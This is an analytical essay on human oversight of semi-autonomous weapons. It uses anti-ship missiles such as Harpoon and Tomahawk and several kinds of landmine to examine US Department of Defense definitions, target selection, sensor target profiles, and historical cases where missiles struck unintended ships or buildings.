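# Human oversight of semi-autonomous weapons: lessons from fire-and-forget missiles and landmines

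## Missiles, mines and the decisions people make in advance

A semi-autonomous weapon finishes an attack by itself, on a target that a person has chosen. A familiar example is the homing missile, which steers itself to an enemy ship or aircraft after a crew picks the target and fires. A landmine also finishes an attack by itself, but nobody has chosen its target, and it explodes under whatever presses on it. Human oversight of such weapons means people deciding what the weapon will attack and keeping some ability to stop it. Most of this oversight is easy to overlook because it happens before a missile flies or a mine explodes.

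Moored contact mines, which go off when a hull strikes them, were already a serious danger to battleships in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Homing weapons, which steer towards what they sense, arrived in the Second World War. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Robert Work (2021) traces the American ones back to the Mk-24 "Fido", a torpedo that aircraft dropped against German submarines from May 1943. It used hydrophones (underwater microphones) to home in on a submarine's noise. The Bat, a glide bomb with its own radar, followed against ships in 1945. The AIM-9, a missile that homes in on an aircraft's heat, was first used in combat in 1958. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, calls such weapons "fire-and-forget" because they need no further help from the operator after release.

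### Two attacks, step by step

Suppose a warship's helicopter finds an enemy frigate 60 kilometres away. The crew know the frigate's position, course and speed. They have some evidence of what it is, perhaps the type of radar it is using, and a picture of other traffic nearby that may be good or poor. They decide that this vessel is the target, that they may lawfully attack it, and that they should attack now. They also choose when in its flight the missile should switch on its seeker, the sensor and processor in its nose.

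Then the crew fires. The missile flies to that point, its seeker scans the sea ahead and locks on to a radar echo, and the missile steers into it. This is called lock-on after launch, because the seeker first detects the target while the missile is in flight. At 300 metres a second the flight takes a little over three minutes, and a frigate doing 30 knots covers about three kilometres in that time. So the crew's information about a few kilometres of water has to stay accurate for three minutes. If the missile has no data link, the crew can't stop the attack after launch, even if a ferry sails into the area.

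Suppose army engineers bury anti-vehicle mines across a road. They know the ground, the route that enemy armour will probably take, and how the fighting is going that week. They choose the spot, the type of mine (and so the weight that sets it off), and whether to fence and record the minefield. They don't know which vehicle will drive over a mine, on which day, or who will be inside. All of that is still undecided when they arm the mines and leave, and is determined only when a wheel presses on one. Such mines are victim-activated, meaning that the person or vehicle that encounters one sets it off.

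The last chance to stop is harder to identify with landmines. Someone with a good map can come back and remove them, so in one sense the chance lasts as long as the minefield does. But nobody ever has a chance to decide about the specific lorry that turns on to the road, because nobody knows it is coming. A command-detonated charge can use the same explosive, but an operator chooses when to set it off. A soldier watching the road can see the lorry, decide whether to attack it, and hold back at any point before firing.

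With both missiles and mines, people finish deciding before the attack happens, and the device then carries it out. Saying that the missile is under human control and the mine is not therefore overstates human control over the missile. A missile crew decides to attack one ship that it has detected, and what it knows has to stay true for minutes. Engineers who mine a road may need what they know to stay true for years.

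### Who selects the target

American policy classifies weapons by much the same difference. The US Department of Defense sets out the definitions in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive it first issued in 2012. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, and the American terms have spread into the wider debate. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

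The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where engaging a target means attacking it. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning they are designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement, including after a malfunction, before the damage becomes unacceptable. Work gives the Patriot air-defence system and the Navy's Aegis as examples, since both have an automatic mode for raids too large for people to handle one missile at a time. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that its users intend to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

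Almost every function except target selection can be automatic in both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense lets a semi-autonomous weapon find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in, but the operator must select the targets. Work distinguishes the two kinds of weapon by the order of events. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it. The distinction rests on selection because that is when somebody judges that a particular object is an enemy and a proper thing to attack, and tracking and steering carry out that judgement.

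Much therefore depends on the word "select", which Work uses to mean both deciding what to attack and picking an object out of a sensor's view. He writes that American forces long ago gave weapons "their proxy to select and engage targets" in the last stage of an attack, but also that these weapons still count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. His example of the CBU-105 shows both meanings. This bomb releases 40 small "skeets" over a group of armoured vehicles, and each skeet finds and attacks a vehicle by itself. The aircrew selected the group, but nobody selected the particular vehicle that any one skeet hit.

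The department keeps this from erasing the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons by limiting what counts as a group. A particular formation of tanks qualifies, but a general class of targets or a single model of tank does not. Without that limit, an operator could "select" every tank of a given model, release a weapon over a province and call it semi-autonomous. The limit also keeps landmines from counting as semi-autonomous, because the people who lay them have at most chosen a class of target. Going by the wording alone, a mine would then seem to be autonomous, although a pressure plate arguably doesn't "identify" anything, which is how the department defines selection. In practice the question doesn't arise, because the directive does not apply to mines.

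A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous only if its users rely on tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that, when the seeker switches on, only the selected targets are in its acquisition basket, the area where it can detect and lock on to something. The seeker may well be able to lock on to the wrong ship, so the missile's classification depends on what the crew intend and how carefully they fire. Because autonomous weapons are defined by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what their users intend, the same hardware can meet both definitions.

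Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses the Altius drone, which the arms company Anduril has marketed as able to run a whole mission under an operator's supervision. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023, however, that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. If so, a drone that could count as autonomous is in service as a semi-autonomous one. The article also describes how a target selection can become outdated. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks. In Just Security's view, doing so would arguably break the link to the original human judgement. The same problem arises with the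 frigate, where the gap is three minutes instead of 20.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public argument uses different terms, based on a "loop" of detecting something, deciding about it and acting. In Work's account, a human is in the loop when the weapon performs a step and then waits for a person to act before it continues. A human is on the loop when the weapon can sense, decide and act unaided while a person supervises and can abort. "Out of the loop" usually means that the weapon, once active, needs no approval and nobody can intervene.

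Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. The match is very rough, because the fire-and-forget missile does not fit it. American policy classes that missile as semi-autonomous, yet after launch it needs no further human input and cannot be aborted. The crew are out of the loop if one considers only the period after launch, as the engineers are with their mines, but people made every judgement that mattered if one starts from when the helicopter finds the frigate. The label therefore depends on the period considered, which those who use it seldom specify.

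The Pentagon's definition of a human in the loop is much weaker than Work's. The April 2026 revision of its targeting doctrine is unpublished, but Bloomberg's reporters reviewed the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries their account. The doctrine defines human-in-the-loop systems as those "in which a human initiates actions". Firing a missile easily meets that condition, and arming a mine arguably does too. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but under the doctrine's definition, that promise would allow a great many weapons that nobody can recall.

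A larger problem is that all three labels describe a person's role only while the weapon is running. They leave out what people decided beforehand: which objects the sensor will respond to, how much ground or sea the weapon covers, how long it stays live, how good the intelligence must be before anyone fires, and whether to use the weapon at all near a shipping lane or a village. Two weapons that both run with nobody watching can differ enormously in all of these.

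The US Department of Defense directive requires that weapon designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which they can do before launch as well as after it. Work stresses that the directive does not require a human in the loop or on the loop, although it is commonly misread that way. Work also notes that some critics think "meaningful" control must include the power to intervene and deactivate the weapon at any step. That standard is clear and appealing, but a heat-seeking missile in flight would fail it, so anyone who defends it has to explain either what was always wrong with heat-seeking missiles or why they are an exception.

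### Three duties and five controls

The law of armed conflict places three duties on attackers, set out in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. None is defined in terms of a human "in the loop". Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm attackers expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry out an attack to take every feasible step to check the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

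A crew with a frigate in view can carry out all three duties, because it can identify the object, examine the surroundings and hold fire until launch. The engineers have the same duties, but for an attack they cannot yet describe. They can estimate the traffic on a road, but they cannot weigh the harm to a bus they know nothing about, and they will not be there to call off the attack. Any protection for the bus therefore has to be in place before they leave.

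Safeguards can often be put in place in advance, as the CAPTOR mine shows. The US Navy fielded it in 1979 as a torpedo in a capsule moored in deep water. Its sonar detected passing submarines, and it released the torpedo at a hostile one. After activation nobody chose the target or supervised the attack, and Work classes the mine as autonomous. He still rates its risk of an unintended engagement, an attack on something its users never meant to hit, as extremely low. The mine disregarded surface ships and responded only to a particular acoustic signature, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and avoid them. He also says there were no civilian objects at that depth. This is a little too strong, since research submersibles and telephone cables exist, but neither has an acoustic signature much like a Soviet submarine's.

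These cases involve five means of control: selecting the target beforehand, restricting what triggers the sensor, limiting how long the weapon is live, limiting where it can act, and supervising it once it is on. The missile crew select the target, and the missile's short flight limits how far the attack can go wrong. CAPTOR's users gave up target selection and relied on restricting the sensor and the location. Engineers who mine an unwatched road give up both selection and supervision, and a pressure plate is a far cruder filter than sonar, so they have to rely mostly on limits of time and place.

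## Selecting a missile's target before launch

A missile crew exercises most of its control by choosing the target before firing. But a homing missile steers towards whatever its seeker locks on to, and if the seeker locks on in flight, the missile usually has no way to identify the particular ship the crew chose. The crew has to use timing, geometry and knowledge of nearby traffic to get the seeker to lock on to that ship. This is fairly easy at short range but quickly gets harder as the range grows.

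### From detection to impact

Harpoon, a jet-powered anti-ship missile that entered US Navy service in 1977, is a good example because its makers have changed its targeting several times. According to the technical history *Boeing (McDonnell Douglas) AGM/RGM/UGM-84 Harpoon*, the ship-launched version has a range of about 75 nautical miles (140 kilometres), and more than 7,500 anti-ship Harpoons have been built.

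An engagement starts with detection. At most of these ranges, the target is below the horizon for the firing ship's radar, so the first report usually comes from an aircraft, another ship, or a receiver that picks up the target's radar transmissions. Radar measures distance and direction, but a single receiver measures only direction, so the distance is a guess until someone takes a bearing from another position.

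Somebody then has to identify the contact, often without seeing it. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a fighter pilot attacking beyond visual range. The pilot sees only a radar contact on a screen and judges what it is from its height, its speed, its response to an electronic friend-or-foe signal and the general situation. A mistake at this stage carries through all the later ones, because a working missile will home in on the wrong object as accurately as on the right one. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people made most of those errors. Evidence from a land war against insurgents is of little use for estimating error rates at sea, but it shows that selecting a target before launch does not protect people if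 the selection is wrong.

Before launch, the crew enters the target's expected position and chooses how the missile's seeker will behave. A syllabus from the US Navy's air training command (CNATRA, 2002) requires students to learn four seeker search patterns that aircrew can select before firing. Crews on ships with later fire-control equipment can also program turning points into the route so that the missile's approach doesn't reveal where it came from. But a detour adds flight time, which gives the target longer to move.

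Harpoon flies the middle part of its route low, on internal guidance, with its radar off. It cannot detect ships until the radar switches on, which protects any trawler or ferry it passes over or near before then.

The radar switches on at a preset distance from the target's expected position and scans ahead. If the seeker finds an acceptable echo, it locks on and the missile steers towards it, even if the crew expected the target to be elsewhere. The original version then climbed to about 1,800 metres and dived, while later ones can stay just above the waves. A delayed fuse lets the 221-kilogram warhead enter the hull before it explodes. If the original version found no target, it destroyed itself. The crew makes its last decision at launch, but its estimate of the target's position affects where the missile searches until the seeker locks on.

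### Locking on before or after firing

Some missiles lock on to a target before launch. The seeker is following an object when the operator fires, so the operator can check that it is the right one and hold fire if it isn't. Locking on before launch restricts the range, because the seeker has to detect the target from the launch point, and an attacker that close is often within reach of the target's own weapons. The lock can also break in flight, for instance when an aircraft releases flares, and the seeker may then pick up an object the operator hasn't checked.

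A missile that locks on after launch may carry no data about the particular aircraft or ship its crew selected. In the air-to-air case that Scharre and Horowitz describe, the missile flies to a point in space, where its seeker starts searching for any object that fits its settings. The pilot has in effect chosen a place and time, and relies on the enemy aircraft being the only suitable object there.

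They argue that this is less novel than it sounds. Their example is the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then began to home in on propeller noise. Submarine crews found a ship and aimed at it, rather than sending the torpedo to search the ocean, and relied on the sensor to correct errors in their aim. In use, the Wren therefore resembled an unguided projectile with a correction added. This is a fair description of how crews used it, but although homing makes a miss less likely, it also makes some misses more dangerous, because a torpedo that misses one ship may find another.

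Some recent drones let the operator choose a target from live video seconds before impact, so the choice has almost no time to become outdated. Just Security describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles until it crashes into a target), which a person flew until the final dive. Its guidance could then pursue the selected target even if the data link failed. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators likewise picked the target groups on their screens, and the drones could finish the attack after losing the signal. Choosing this late requires a video link that works until that moment, which a crew firing an older anti-ship missile over the horizon doesn't have.

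### Keeping other ships out of the basket

The Department of Defense classes a lock-on-after-launch missile as semi-autonomous provided crews do what they can to have only selected targets in the acquisition basket when the seeker activates. The basket's size depends on how far the seeker can detect a ship, how widely it scans and where it switches on. The missile can home in only on objects its seeker accepts, so one that follows radar transmissions, for example, won't respond to a ship with its radar off. Crews can keep other ships out of the basket by switching the seeker on late, choosing a narrow search pattern, getting a fresh position just before launch, or approaching from a side where no other ship is near the target, and they can also decide not to fire.

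The word "targets" in the condition should be read as anything the seeker might accept as a target, not only enemy ships. If it meant only things that the attacker might want to hit, a ferry in the basket wouldn't count, and the condition wouldn't protect the people who need it most.

The directive asks crews to maximize the probability that a missile engages only the selected target, but it doesn't set a minimum. A crew firing into a crowded strait could do everything possible and still have only an even chance of hitting the right ship. The directive's standard is therefore weaker than Scharre and Horowitz's statement that the pilot "ensures" that the missile engages only the intended aircraft. The directive's glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, but it doesn't give a figure for those levels.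 So knowing that a missile counts as semi-autonomous reveals very little about how often it will hit what its crew selected. The commander's orders, the rules of engagement and the legal duty to take precautions determine whether a particular shot is good enough.

### Harpoon with and without a range

When a Harpoon crew knows both the bearing and the range, it can set the radar to switch on close to the target's expected position or further away. According to the technical history, switching on close requires a more precise position but gives the enemy less opportunity to fool the seeker with electronic countermeasures. It also lowers the risk of hitting the wrong ship, since the radar is on for a shorter stretch of sea and fewer other ships are exposed to it. But if the target has moved further than expected, the seeker may never find it.

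Sometimes the crew knows only the target's bearing, perhaps because it has detected the target's radar from one position. In Harpoon's bearing-only launch mode, the crew fires in the target's general direction, and the missile's radar is on from the beginning, scanning 45 degrees to each side of the flight path. The missile therefore has no period with its radar off in which it would pass other ships harmlessly. If the target is a warship 50 miles away, the missile may first detect a merchant ship 20 miles away.

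A rough calculation shows how much more sea a bearing-only shot exposes. Suppose the seeker can detect a large ship 10 nautical miles ahead and scans 45 degrees to either side. It then covers a band about 14 miles wide, or roughly 850 square nautical miles over a 60-mile flight. The real detection range varies with the ship, the weather and the missile's height, and a missile that locks on early doesn't search the rest of the band. But the crew has to know what traffic is in the whole band before firing. In mid-ocean during a major war, the crew might be reasonably confident that no merchant ships are there, and the shot could then meet the directive's condition. Near a busy port, it would be very hard to justify.

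The Federation of American Scientists notes that Harpoon's designers meant it to sink warships in the open ocean, where the sea around a target is often empty. Targets near coasts are harder to find, because land and other ships can hide them or produce echoes. Defense Industry Daily's *Ships Ahoy! The Harpoon Missile Family* describes how the later Block II version uses shoreline data from the launching ship or aircraft to help with this.

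Another upgrade loosened the crew's control. If its first search failed, the Block 1D, which first flew in 1991, flew a cloverleaf pattern and kept looking until it ran out of fuel, instead of destroying itself. The Navy cancelled that version in 1993, but the Block 1G upgrade kept the feature. A crew that has checked the area where the seeker first switches on may not have checked everywhere the cloverleaf will take the missile. The directive's condition refers to the moment when the seeker activates, so it fits a missile that locks on at once much better than one that keeps searching.

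### How far a ship can move

A ship can keep moving between its last reliable sighting and the start of the seeker's search. If the missile is launched a time *d* after the sighting and travels a distance *R* at speed *V*, a ship with speed *v* could be anywhere within a circle of radius *v* × (*d* + *R*/*V*) when the search begins. The area of that circle grows with the square of the time since the sighting.

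The area that a ship at a given speed could reach before a missile arrives grows with the square of the flight time. A 550-knot missile takes about 6.5 minutes to fly 60 nautical miles. That speed is slightly below the 292 metres a second, or about 567 knots, that CSIS gives for Harpoon, and the distance is within the range of more than 67 nautical miles advertised by Boeing, its manufacturer. A 30-knot ship can travel 3.3 nautical miles in that time, so it may be anywhere in a circle of about 34 square nautical miles. If a 480-knot missile is fired at the same ship from 250 nautical miles away, the flight takes 31 minutes, less than five times as long, but the circle grows to about 770 square nautical miles, some 23 times larger.

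Delay before launch widens both circles. A report has to reach the ship, somebody has to evaluate it, and the crew has to prepare the missile. Ten minutes for all of this would be quick, and the effect is already large:

| Distance and missile speed | Delay before launch | Ship can move | Area it may be in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 miles at 550 knots | none | 3.3 miles | 34 square miles |
| 60 miles at 550 knots | 10 minutes | 8.3 miles | 215 square miles |
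| 250 miles at 480 knots | none | 15.6 miles | 770 square miles |
| 250 miles at 480 knots | 10 minutes | 20.6 miles | 1,340 square miles |

*All distances are in nautical miles.*

The delay adds more area to the long shot's circle, but the short shot's circle grows more in proportion, becoming over six times larger. Firing from close range therefore loses much of its advantage if the information is ten minutes old.

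These circles show the worst case for a ship's movement. Ships take time to turn and are usually headed for a destination, and the launching crew aims at the position it predicts from the target's course. A frigate that doesn't know it is under attack will probably be near that position. But the calculation also assumes that the first position was exact. A receiver with a bearing error of 2 degrees would misplace the ship by 2 miles at a distance of 60 miles, and by almost 9 miles at 250, before the ship had moved.

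The size of the circle matters to bystanders because the seeker has to search most of it to be confident of finding the target. Suppose there is on average one other ship in every 100 square nautical miles, scattered at random. The circle of 34 square nautical miles would contain no other ship about 71 per cent of the time. The circle of 770 square nautical miles would contain nearly eight on average, and none only about once in 2,000 attempts. Real traffic bunches into shipping lanes, so the true figures vary a great deal from place to place, but nobody firing at long range can assume that the target will be alone.

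### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The US Navy faced this difficulty with the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, a version of the long-range Tomahawk cruise missile that it fielded in the early 1980s. The missile used a radar seeker very similar to Harpoon's, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*. Crews fired it along a bearing with an estimated range. If it hadn't detected a target by the end of that flight, Work writes, it began a search pattern to cover the area that the target ship could have reached at maximum speed since launch, which is the circle in the table.

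Work classes the anti-ship Tomahawk as autonomous because of its long flight, although its crew fired it at a ship that somebody had detected. Harpoon shared most of its seeker technology, and Harpoon crews also started with an enemy ship, but the Tomahawk flew for longer. By the time it arrived, its seeker could easily find a different ship from the one somebody had picked.

Naval officers saw the problem at the time. In the journal *Proceedings* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1985), one writer asked whether the Navy had spent millions on a missile it couldn't use at sea. The writer asked how a crew could tell whether friendly or neutral ships were near a target it couldn't see, and how it would find out what it had hit without risking a pilot to look.

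The blog Naval Gazing (2020) reports a simulation from the 1980s in which 139 missiles were fired. Of these, 17 hit the intended target, 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships and 61 hit none of these. The Navy had wanted 90 per cent to hit the intended target, but only 12 per cent did. Naval Gazing judges the result less harshly, since half the missiles hit an enemy ship, and a commander in an all-out war at sea might have been content with that. For someone assessing human control the result is much worse, because more than three-quarters of the hits were on ships that nobody had selected. These figures are second-hand, and the number of neutral ships hit in any simulation depends heavily on how many its designers included. They indicate what worried the Navy, but they don't provide an error rate for the weapon.

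The missile left service in the 1990s. Seaforces Online's *rgm-109 tomahawk ugm tlam*, an enthusiasts' reference page, gives the year as 1994 and states that the Navy converted the missiles for land attack. A later U.S. Naval Institute article explains that the missile's career was short because the fleet could not then identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and because a fast ship could travel far during a subsonic missile's flight. According to Work, the missile never saw combat, but he gives no reason for its retirement. He writes that officials declined to field LOCAAS, an experimental American weapon that searched for missile launchers on land, because they feared unintended engagements.

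There is good evidence that the Navy couldn't reliably supply the Tomahawk with targets, but much less evidence that the danger to neutral ships ended its service. The two problems are closely related, since a fleet that can't locate its target usually can't tell what is near the target either. The collapse of the Soviet Union would also have weakened the case for the missile by removing the surface fleet it was mainly meant to sink.

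Later missiles address the problem with a data link. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 4* describes the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, which has both a seeker and a link and is meant to restore the long-range anti-ship role. The US Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) lists in-flight updates and an abort option among the improvements in Harpoon Block II+. If a new position reaches the missile one minute before its seeker switches on, a 30-knot ship can move only half a mile in that time. The circle it could be in then covers less than one square nautical mile, whether the missile has flown 60 miles or 250. This works only if someone is still watching the target and the link survives jamming. Without updates, the missile must do more of the searching itself, which is one of the issues in the later dispute over the US Long Range Anti-Ship Missile.

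### When missiles hit something else

The best-known wartime case is that of the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship that Britain had requisitioned to carry helicopters and stores during the Falklands War. On 25 May 1982, two Argentine jets fired Exocet missiles at radar contacts in a British naval group, apparently hoping to hit an aircraft carrier. British warships fired chaff, clouds of metallized strips that reflect radar. On the usual account, the chaff drew the missiles away from a warship, and they then hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*. Twelve people died. The pilots had deliberately fired at a contact they couldn't identify with any confidence, and the missiles' seekers ended up following a different echo. The ship was carrying military equipment and was very probably a lawful target, so this was a failure of selection more than an attack on a protected object.

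In December 1988 a US Navy fighter fired a Harpoon in an exercise near Hawaii, and it struck the *Jagvivek*, an Indian-owned merchant ship, killing a sailor. The encyclopedia article *AGM 84* reports that the Navy had issued a warning to shipping, but the *Jagvivek* left port before receiving it and strayed into the test range. The accident could happen without a seeker malfunction because the crew relied on the area being empty, which depended on every ship receiving the warning.

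The loss of the Iranian support ship *Konarak* on 10 May 2020 is closer to this than to the Falklands case. During an exercise in the Gulf of Oman, an Iranian warship's missile hit the *Konarak* and killed 19 sailors. Iran's navy said that the *Konarak* had been positioning a practice target and hadn't moved far enough away. If so, the crew had selected a proper target but fired with another Iranian ship in the acquisition basket, which the American condition is meant to prevent. A longer safety distance, or a check on the *Konarak*'s position before launch, would probably have saved it.

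On 1 July 2016, a Taiwanese patrol ship in harbour at Zuoying fired a Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile, without orders during a drill. According to the navy, a petty officer had the firing system in combat mode instead of training mode and was working without proper supervision. The missile flew about 75 kilometres and hit a fishing boat, killing its captain. Nobody had selected a target, so the accident was a failure of launch controls, such as the mode switch and supervision by an officer, rather than a targeting error. But the missile's seeker made the outcome worse, because an unguided rocket fired by mistake would almost certainly have fallen into the sea.

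A crew can also select a target that isn't there. In 1986 the American cruiser *Yorktown* fired two Harpoons, and early reports credited it with hitting a patrol boat. Action reports later indicated that the target may have been false and that the missiles had hit no ship. Nobody was hurt, but the missiles' seekers could have locked on to whatever else was in the area.

A handful of cases can't show how often these errors happen. Calculating a rate requires the number of launches as well as the number of errors, and the number of Harpoons built, 7,500, can't be used instead because most were never fired in combat. The count would have to separate launches with other ships near the target from those without, since selection is tested only when other ships are nearby. The known cases are also a biased sample. A merchant sailor's death during an exercise gets reported, whereas a wartime missile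 that hits a different enemy ship from the one its crew selected may be recorded as a success.

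## What a weapon's sensor accepts as a target

The Harpoon that hit the *Jagvivek* followed a radar echo that met its criteria for a target. Radar measures where an object is and how strongly it reflects, and a merchant ship reflects much as a warship does, so the echo did not show that the ship was a merchant vessel. Sensors detect weight, heat, magnetism, sound or radio waves, but not whether something is an enemy, so a designer or operator has to decide beforehand which readings will count as a target.

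The sensor readings that a weapon accepts as a target make up its target profile. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from a British group that campaigns on weapons law, describes the process in three steps: a sensor produces data, a mechanism compares the data with the profile, and the weapon applies force if they match. In a landmine, the mechanism can be as simple as a spring that gives way under enough weight, while a missile uses a processor.

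Designers start with the kind of object they want to hit, such as tanks, and choose features that a sensor can measure. The weapon then attacks whatever has those features, which can include things nobody meant to attack and exclude some intended targets. Reducing one error usually means accepting more of the other. A naval mine that responds only to the recorded sound of one enemy ship will ignore almost all other traffic, but it may also ignore that ship if a new propeller changes its sound. A mine with less specific criteria misses fewer targets but hits more bystanders, so its users have to be more careful about where they place it.

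### Four triggers and what else sets them off

A typical anti-personnel mine explodes when more than about 10 kilograms presses on it. Most two-year-olds weigh more than that, as do goats and large dogs. A tripwire responds to a pull, so a soldier, a shepherd or a cow can set it off. Anti-vehicle mines need a much heavier load, and Article 36 gives 150 kilograms as an example. That threshold protects most people on foot, but buses, tractors and loaded carts exceed it, as tanks do.

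Some anti-vehicle mines have an anti-handling device, which detonates the mine if somebody tries to move it, or a fuze so sensitive that a person can trigger it. Diplomats have long argued over these mines because their sensitivity lets people set off a weapon meant for vehicles.

Magnetic triggers are somewhat more selective. Steel distorts the magnetic field around it, and a magnetic mine explodes when a large enough steel object passes close by, so a pedestrian or a wooden cart won't normally set it off. The American BLU-91/B, part of the Gator system, works this way, but Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch warned in CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* that vehicles other than the intended ones could detonate it. At sea, a magnetic mine can respond to a steel-hulled merchant ship as well as to a warship.

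Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar transmissions. Their target profile is a set of radio frequencies and pulse patterns, and any transmitter that matches it may attract the missile. How well the profile protects civilians depends on which radars it includes. Few civilians operate anything that resembles the fire-control radar of an air-defence battery, whereas many warships carry the same navigation radars as trawlers. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) quotes Israel Aerospace Industries' claim that its Harpy loitering munition destroys "emitting enemy radar", but an antenna can detect only that a radar is emitting, not whether it belongs to an enemy.

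Sensor-fuzed anti-armour weapons combine readings from more than one sensor. Germany's SMArt 155 is an artillery shell that releases two submunitions, or smaller explosive devices, above the target area. Each spins as it descends by parachute, so its sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral. An infrared sensor detects heat, and a short-wavelength radar detects metal and shape. If the combined readings fit an armoured vehicle, the submunition fires a metal slug down through the roof. The skeet warheads in the American CBU-105 combine an infrared sensor with a laser that measures the height of objects below.

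Requiring two sensor readings to agree removes many false matches. A campfire is hot but has the wrong shape, and a lorry that has stood all night has roughly the right shape but is cold. If each test wrongly accepted 5 per cent of other objects, the two together would accept only 0.25 per cent, provided their errors were unrelated. For vehicles, however, the errors are closely related. A lorry at the end of a long drive is hot, metallic and vehicle-shaped, so its chance of passing both tests is much higher than 0.25 per cent. A tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender may also pass both tests.

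### The same profile in different places

How well a profile picks out lawful targets also depends on what else is nearby. Suppose *T* tanks and *C* civilian vehicles come within reach of a weapon that attacks a proportion *a* of the tanks and *b* of the civilian vehicles. The share of its attacks that fall on tanks is *aT* / (*aT* + *bC*).

A good sensor might accept 95 per cent of tanks and 5 per cent of civilian lorries as targets. On a battlefield with ten tanks for every lorry, over 99 per cent of the weapon's attacks would hit tanks. On a road where 200 lorries pass for every tank, fewer than one attack in ten would hit a tank.

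A pressure plate on a village path is about the worst case. It responds to soldiers and villagers alike, so *a* and *b* are equal, and the chance that its victim is a soldier depends entirely on how often each group walks there. If 30 villagers use the path every day and a patrol of ten soldiers uses it once a month, villagers account for about 900 of the month's 910 crossings. If each crossing is equally likely to set off the mine, the chance that the victim is a soldier is about 1 per cent.

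By contrast, *b* is close to zero for a missile that responds only to naval air-defence radars, because fishing boats and container ships don't carry them. If the missile is fired in mid-ocean, there are also few other ships nearby. The main danger is to friendly or neutral navies that have bought the same radar.

Even a very low error rate can matter if lawful targets are rare enough. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined why American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003. The batteries had engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. The board pointed out that with so many friendly aircraft in view, even very unlikely failures could cause fatal mistakes.

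In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships, tanks and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets through their location, purpose or use, and can quickly stop being lawful targets when these change. A requisitioned civilian vehicle is a target while it carries soldiers to the front but probably not on the way back to its owner, even though its weight, heat and shape are the same on both trips.

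The proposed limit would remove many of the worst matches, but a weapon that attacked only tanks could still do unlawful harm. A profile usually describes only the target, so a tank next to a full bus matches as well as a tank in an empty field, even though the rule of proportionality might forbid attacking the first but not the second. Somebody therefore has to know beforehand that no buses will be near the tanks.

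That person also needs to know everything the profile accepts, including what the designers didn't intend. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines in general. If its makers test it only on armoured vehicles, they may tell commanders that it attacks armoured vehicles, which is true but dangerously incomplete. The tests have to include lorries, buses and tractors. Anyone can work out most of what will set off a pressure plate, but even the designers of a learned image recognition system may be unable to work out what it will accept.

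Some diplomats and engineers have suggested giving weapons profiles of things they must not attack. A missile might break off if its sensor detected the emblem on an ambulance. Article 36 objects that the law presumes people and objects to be civilian in cases of doubt, whereas a list of recognizable exceptions puts the burden on civilians to mark themselves. This is a good reason not to treat such a filter as permission to attack everything else, but a much weaker reason to leave the filter out, since an imperfect one might still save some ambulances.

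### Sofia and Najaf

Two attacks with the AGM-88 HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, went wrong in quite different ways.

On 28 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a Yugoslav ground radar locked on to a NATO jet. The pilot fired a HARM at the radar in self-defence. CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia* quotes NATO's spokesman as saying that the missile strayed after the radar was turned off. The missile flew into Bulgaria and wrecked an empty house in a suburb of Sofia, 30 to 40 miles beyond the border, but nobody was hurt.

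The pilot had chosen a proper target, and the missile's sensor didn't misidentify the house as a radar. Its narrow profile depended on a signal that the enemy could switch off, and once the signal stopped, the missile had nothing to follow. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* reports speculation by analysts that Yugoslav forces exploited this deliberately, provoking a shot near the border and then shutting down their radar. Later anti-radiation missiles keep heading for the radar's last known position, which partly solves the problem.

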